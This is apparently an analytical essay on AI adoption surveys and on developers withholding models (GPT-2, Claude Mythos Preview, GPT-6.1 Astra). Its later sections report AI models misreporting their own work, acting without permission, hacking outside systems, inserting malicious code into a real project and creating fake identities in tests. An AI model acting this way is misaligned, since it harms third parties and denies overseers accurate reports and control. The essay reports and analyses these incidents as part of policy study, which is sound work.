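President Trump's statements about AI varied during 2026. In September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*,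 2026).

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the Action Plan also combined dislike of regulation with concern about dangerous models. The difference in late 2026 is that the president talks about the danger in public. It is not yet clear what the task force will do, and the announcements don't change the goal of getting more Americans to use AI.

### The reasons businesses give

All three governments assume they know why firms hold back from adopting AI. Their own statisticians have asked about the reasons, and the answers differ so much that it is worth checking who was asked.

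The European figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2025 about 70% of the firms it asked said they lacked the expertise to use AI, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about data protection. Only 18% said AI was not useful to them. The AI Council at BCCI infers that most of these firms were not rejecting AI on its merits, and that they needed training and legal guidance more than persuasion. As it also explains, Eurostat puts the question only to firms that have considered using AI and do not use it, which are a small minority:

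| Firms with ten or more employees, 2025 | EU | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| Considered AI but do not use it | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Do not use AI and never considered it | about 69% | about 87% |
| Lack expertise, as a share of those that considered it | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Lack expertise, as a share of all firms | 7.8% | 3.6% |

Firms leave this group once they decide AI is useful and find the staff to start using it, while firms that see no use for AI may never consider it and so never join. The remaining firms are mostly those that want AI but have been unable to adopt it, which helps explain why few of them call it useless. Eurostat has no reasons from the other 69%.

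The last two rows of the table show how easily the figures mislead. Among firms that considered AI, a lack of expertise is as common in Bulgaria as elsewhere. As a share of all firms, it seems less than half as common in Bulgaria, because so few firms there considered AI. Euronews (2026) came across the same effect among medium-sized companies. Danish and Finnish firms were among the most likely to report a lack of expertise, though both countries are usually near the top for adoption. Euronews attributed this to self-criticism, but a simpler explanation is that more Danish and Finnish firms had considered AI and so were asked the question.

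Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why they had none. These were 56% of American firms, and 61.6% of them answered that AI was not applicable to their business (Poets & Quants, 2026). That is about 35 in every 100 American firms. The comparable European figure, for firms that considered AI and found it not useful, is 2 in 100. Most of the difference probably arises because the US survey asked a wider group of firms.

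The fullest list of reasons is for North Carolina, where the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found that results closely matched the country's. A firm could give several:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
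| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

The department presents these as "barriers to AI adoption", and *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, an article by Maggie Smith on its website, calls relevance the leading obstacle. A roofing firm with no use for AI faces no obstacle and needs no government help to adopt it. As in the Italian survey, though, some owners may have seen no use for AI because they did not know what it could do.

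The Census Bureau's figures also need careful reading because only about one in ten of the businesses it approached replied, though that still came to about 117,000. Most American firms are small, and counting each firm once gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. About 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that those firms employed 32% of workers.

In the Census survey, larger firms were more likely than smaller ones to use AI, and use reached 50 to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. The White House nevertheless claims in its plan that adoption is slow particularly in large, established organisations. It may mean that they are slow compared with what AI could do for them, which a survey of use cannot show. The plan's remarks about hospitals may also be right, since a national average reveals little about any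 one industry. But while the plan cites distrust, lack of understanding, regulation and missing standards, it never mentions the most common reason in the government's own survey, which is that firms without AI think it does not apply to them. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported this more than a year before the White House wrote the plan.

Britain's Office for National Statistics found a similar pattern earlier. When it asked firms about 2023, 39% reported difficulty identifying a use for AI, while 21% mentioned cost and 16% mentioned expertise. The British plan partly responds to this, because Clifford recommended that people who know each industry look for its most promising uses. The wording of the survey answer still implies that a use exists and the firm has failed to find it.

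Firms have probably become more interested in AI since then. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) covered a euro area study in August on why some firms use little or no AI. The study lists skills first among their reasons, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Smaller firms more often found AI irrelevant. The study helpfully includes ethics, which the North Carolina list does not, though some owners there may have put ethical objections under privacy.

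The surveys also help to judge the claim that regulation is holding Europe back. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills explain more than the AI Act does. Eurostat's figures support the point about skills, but more than half of the stuck firms mentioned unclear legal consequences, so the law plays some part. These firms complained of uncertainty, which a strict rule can remove as well as a lax one. Postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems spares firms some cost but may leave them unsure for longer.

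A government could get better answers by asking firms that face barriers to using AI separately from firms that do not see the benefit, as the San Francisco Fed's *AI adoption among small businesses* (2026) does. The first group may want a course, a grant or legal advice. To find out whether the second group is right, the government could test AI in a few similar businesses and publish the results, including any financial losses.

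## AI models that developers chose not to release

OpenAI, in 2019 and 2026, and Anthropic, in 2026, announced or prepared a powerful model and then kept it from the public, a decision known as non-deployment. A business can turn down only a system it is offered, and in these cases the developer held back while some of its customers wanted the model.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
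|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Decision | February 2019 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Main worry | People would use it for fake news and spam | People would use it to break into computers | The model deceived users and went beyond its instructions |
| Early access | Partner researchers | Selected organisations | No public release |
| What followed | Full release after nine months | A similar model with safeguards after two months | A newer model in November |

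### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and had learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI reported that the full model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

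OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences.

The press was less tentative. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Others accused OpenAI of generating hype. A former OpenAI intern who discussed that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) had been shocked by how well the model wrote.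 *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparing the model with Photoshop understated the problem, since fake media had never been so easy to make.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and all 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, partners at four institutions studied the larger versions. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, using white supremacy, jihadism and two other ideologies as examples. OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

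Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that people on online forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but none seemed to have the skills or plans to do it. They thought media attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI drew the interest of some of the people it was worried about by announcing that the model was dangerous. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

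By then the delay offered little protection. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew in August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Other developers had released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

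*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later uses the staged release as an example. It describes the release as an attempt to buy time and suggests improving the approach by having a neutral board decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering.

In 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2, looked back at OpenAI's decision to withhold it. In a passage that Willison saved on his blog, Clark argued that people who forecast AI risks may be right about what will happen, but "have a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how badly. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify acting now. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $20. OpenAI was right that machines would make fake text cheap, but the model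 it withheld was probably too weak to matter much.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei, who signed the GPT-2 announcement with Clark, also co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to a few major technology companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had a model as good. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered the companies up to $100 million worth of free use.

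Many people suspected that Anthropic's Mythos announcement was marketing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a critic who thought it "smells overhyped" and accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The critic's best point was that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* found views ranging from estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars in possible damage to the claim that small, freely available models could do much the same as Mythos. Rob Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist and put the odds of exaggeration at 50/50. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supported the restriction in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thought the model was roughly what one would expect from its size and date, but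 that AI's hacking skills had become "quite scary".

Some outsiders were able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found it more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a weakness in software and working out how to exploit it.

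Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit weaknesses and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people had seen no difference between the two models because they had used scores from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several of the tests were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

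The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to repair software much faster.

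The accusation of pure marketing was therefore wrong, though Anthropic may have overstated the flaw-finding. The restriction achieves its purpose only if defenders repair the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible. That is about 4% fixed, although some repairs may be missing from the list.

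The restriction lasted two months in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This let Anthropic restrict dangerous requests without withholding the whole model.

These measures addressed what outsiders might do with the model. In July, the AI Security Institute was testing that model's successor, Mythos 5, with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Choosing trustworthy users had not prevented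 the incident, since the user was a government body that tests dangerous models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a similar problem that summer, when its agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed certain larger training runs until late August. It then released GPT-6 Astra and planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

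On 28 September OpenAI dropped the launch of a new AI model. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal, and Reuters and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) quotes OpenAI's verdict in its headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. However, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, so customers lost those improvements when OpenAI withheld it.

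OpenAI had withheld a model as an experiment in 2019, and by this time it had written rules for doing so. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with highly dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" for scrapping the model, but found it "incredibly worrying" that a company was making the decision at all. OpenAI has financial reasons to release the best model it can, and it had been slow to tell Australian officials when its agents got into government medical data. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough.

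He also expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt. Some had already done so in August, when OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability. One reader commented on MacRumors (2026), "Hype pumping intensifies before stock market introduction of OpenAI". OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion had some basis. But Jackson pointed out that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and that OpenAI dropped the launch a day before its conference for software developers. It is also harder to see how a company would benefit from saying that its product misleads users than from saying that it is too powerful.

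Later evidence mostly supports the decision. The AI Security Institute reported the same day that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had created fake identities and attacked open-source projects in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own tests showed that the new version was less honest and less careful than GPT-6 Astra, so withholding it was reasonable. The institute's report also gives reason to question whether GPT-6 Astra should have stayed on sale.

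OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited only weeks for a newer model. In December the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, tested with safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Shelving the version between them did not keep strong hacking ability off the market, though OpenAI had not said that was its aim.

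### Gradual release as a safety method

Developers argue that releasing a system gradually is a way to make it safe. OpenAI argued in 2019 that because larger models generally perform better, a developer can publish a small one first, see how people use and abuse it, and apply the lessons to the next. Meanwhile, researchers can work on defences and the public can learn to distrust what it reads. Project Glasswing followed the same reasoning but staged access by user instead of model size, giving the model to defenders before anyone else.

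Releasing a model in stages is much like Rogers's advice to study an innovation while it is still spreading, with the advantage that the developer can stop. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as California withdrew Cruise's permits. OpenAI could not withdraw any stage of its GPT-2 release, because it published the parameters and anyone could copy them. The argument for staged release is therefore weaker for open models than for those that people use through a company's website.

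Comparing each stage only with the one before can also hide how much has changed overall. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because the last increase was small, although the total rise since the May version was 0.84. That rise may have been harmless, but a developer who asks only whether the next model is slightly riskier than the last could approve many small increases in risk without considering the total.

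A small or early version may also not show what a later one will do, and even a released model can have capabilities that nobody discovers for years. Another problem with partner trials is that the developer chooses the partners. A few large companies got Mythos Preview first, though a volunteer maintaining a small but widely used program might have needed it more.

Gradual release does not limit use inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the shelved model. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or when it ships a model. If a model misbehaves on its own, deciding not to sell it removes only part of the danger.

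### Harm that nobody can count

When a developer withholds a model, nobody can name the people it would have harmed, just as nobody can name the people driverless cars would have saved in a city that doesn't allow them. There was little visible misuse of GPT-2 in the nine months before its full release, which might mean that the model was harmless, that the delay worked, or that nobody was looking in the right places.

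The third possibility matters because Solaiman and colleagues could watch public forums but not governments or well-organised criminals, so seeing no misuse was good evidence about amateurs but almost no evidence about skilled groups. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance that amateurs were misusing the model, and that its monitoring would notice them 80% of the time. If it saw nothing, the chance would fall to about 5%. Suppose it also put the chance of misuse by skilled groups at 20%, but would notice them only 5% of the time. After seeing nothing, the chance would still be about 19%.

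The loss to users from withholding a model is nearly as hard to see. People were using the smaller versions of GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry, and they would have had a better tool sooner if OpenAI had released the full model at the start. That loss was probably small in 2019. It was larger in 2026, when the withheld models could do a good deal of useful work.

A developer can make its decision not to release a model easier to check, even though it can't count harms that did not happen. OpenAI could let the AI Security Institute run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and publish both results. If the shelved model ignored its instructions in 3 tasks out of 1,000 and the released one in 1, the released model would be expected to cause about 2,000 fewer such incidents per million tasks. This would be an estimate, since models may behave differently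 in tests, but RAND and Waymo have offered similar estimates for cars. A comparison like this is no longer possible for GPT-2 because too much else has changed.

### Holding back alone

Restraint by one company may only move customers to another. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users promised to switch to Anthropic. Continuing the invented figures, suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the shelved model would ignore its instructions in 3, the model OpenAI's customers already use in 1, and a rival's model in 4. Customers would be safer if they stayed with their current model. But if more than two-thirds of their tasks moved to the rival, there would be more incidents than if OpenAI had released the shelved model.

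Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes two ways for a company to hold back alone. A company that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, which he calls "burning a lead". Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, though the companies that continue will still pose the danger. Anthropic's restriction looks like the first kind. Mythos Preview was very roughly four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the margins of error overlap, and Anthropic waited two months before releasing a model of Mythos Preview's class.

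People often describe competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Carlsmith argues that this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if you build superintelligent AI first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both of you go slowly. Suppose also that a surviving world is worth 100 to you if you lead it, 50 if your rival does and 75 if neither does. Those three values are invented, and the table multiplies each by the chance of survival:

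| Value to you | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush and finish first | 50 | 50 |
| You go slowly | 20 | 67.5 |

Your best response is to rush if your rival rushes and to go slowly if your rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and each side's belief about the other matters a great deal. But if you thought a world led by your rival was worth nothing, a shared one might be worth only 50 to you. Going slowly together would then be worth 45, and you would rush whatever your rival did. The result depends on both the danger and how much each side fears the other's victory.

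Carlsmith's numbers concern extinction, which would kill the company's own staff too. With spam or botched work, customers and strangers bear most of the harm, while the company would lose sales by holding back, so it has weaker reasons to do so alone. Carlsmith is pessimistic about collective restraint overall. He is less pessimistic about national regulation than about agreements between countries, because regulation could restrain all the companies in a country at once. He also accepts that restraint can do damage, for example by concentrating power or giving authoritarian governments an advantage.

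The companies' behaviour in 2026 does not fully fit either picture. Days before OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. In September the heads of both companies joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A public call is easy to make, but by Carlsmith's argument it has some value, because a rival is more likely to hold back if it expects the same in return.

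### How commentators describe restraint

Some descriptions of developers who hold back resemble the old descriptions of late adopters. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the August pause as a loss of nerve, although the article itself explains the safety reasons. In 2023 Clark wrote of an unreleased music generator that the people experimenting with it "are aware of their own power and fear to exercise it", which is close to calling them timid. Zeff's report begins by suggesting that the misbehaviour of AI agents could "stymie the industry's rapid progression", as if rapid progress were normal and the misbehaviour an interruption.

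Few critics, however, called OpenAI or Anthropic backward. Far more often, they accused the companies of boasting, since a developer that withholds a model as dangerous also tells the world how capable it is. Nobody accused the Iowa farmers who kept their own seed of boasting, because turning down hybrid maize did not make it more famous.

Rogers's categories do not fit developers well because developers are suppliers. They know more about the product than their customers do, and when they withhold a model, nobody else can use it, including people who would have used it harmlessly. A closer comparison is an infant formula company that decided not to sell its powder in towns without clean water. Diffusion researchers would have had no adopters to study there, and the company's decision would have appeared on the adoption curve only as a low figure for the town.

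The charge that developers withhold models for publicity is more plausible when they give up little by doing so. In 2019, OpenAI had no product for GPT-2 to compete with, and it gained a great deal of attention. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model while the companies in Project Glasswing tried it out. The charge is weakest for OpenAI's 2026 decision, because the company gave up a launch and had to admit a defect. A sacrifice is some evidence that a company believes its own warning, but a company can sincerely believe a mistaken warning, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-2.
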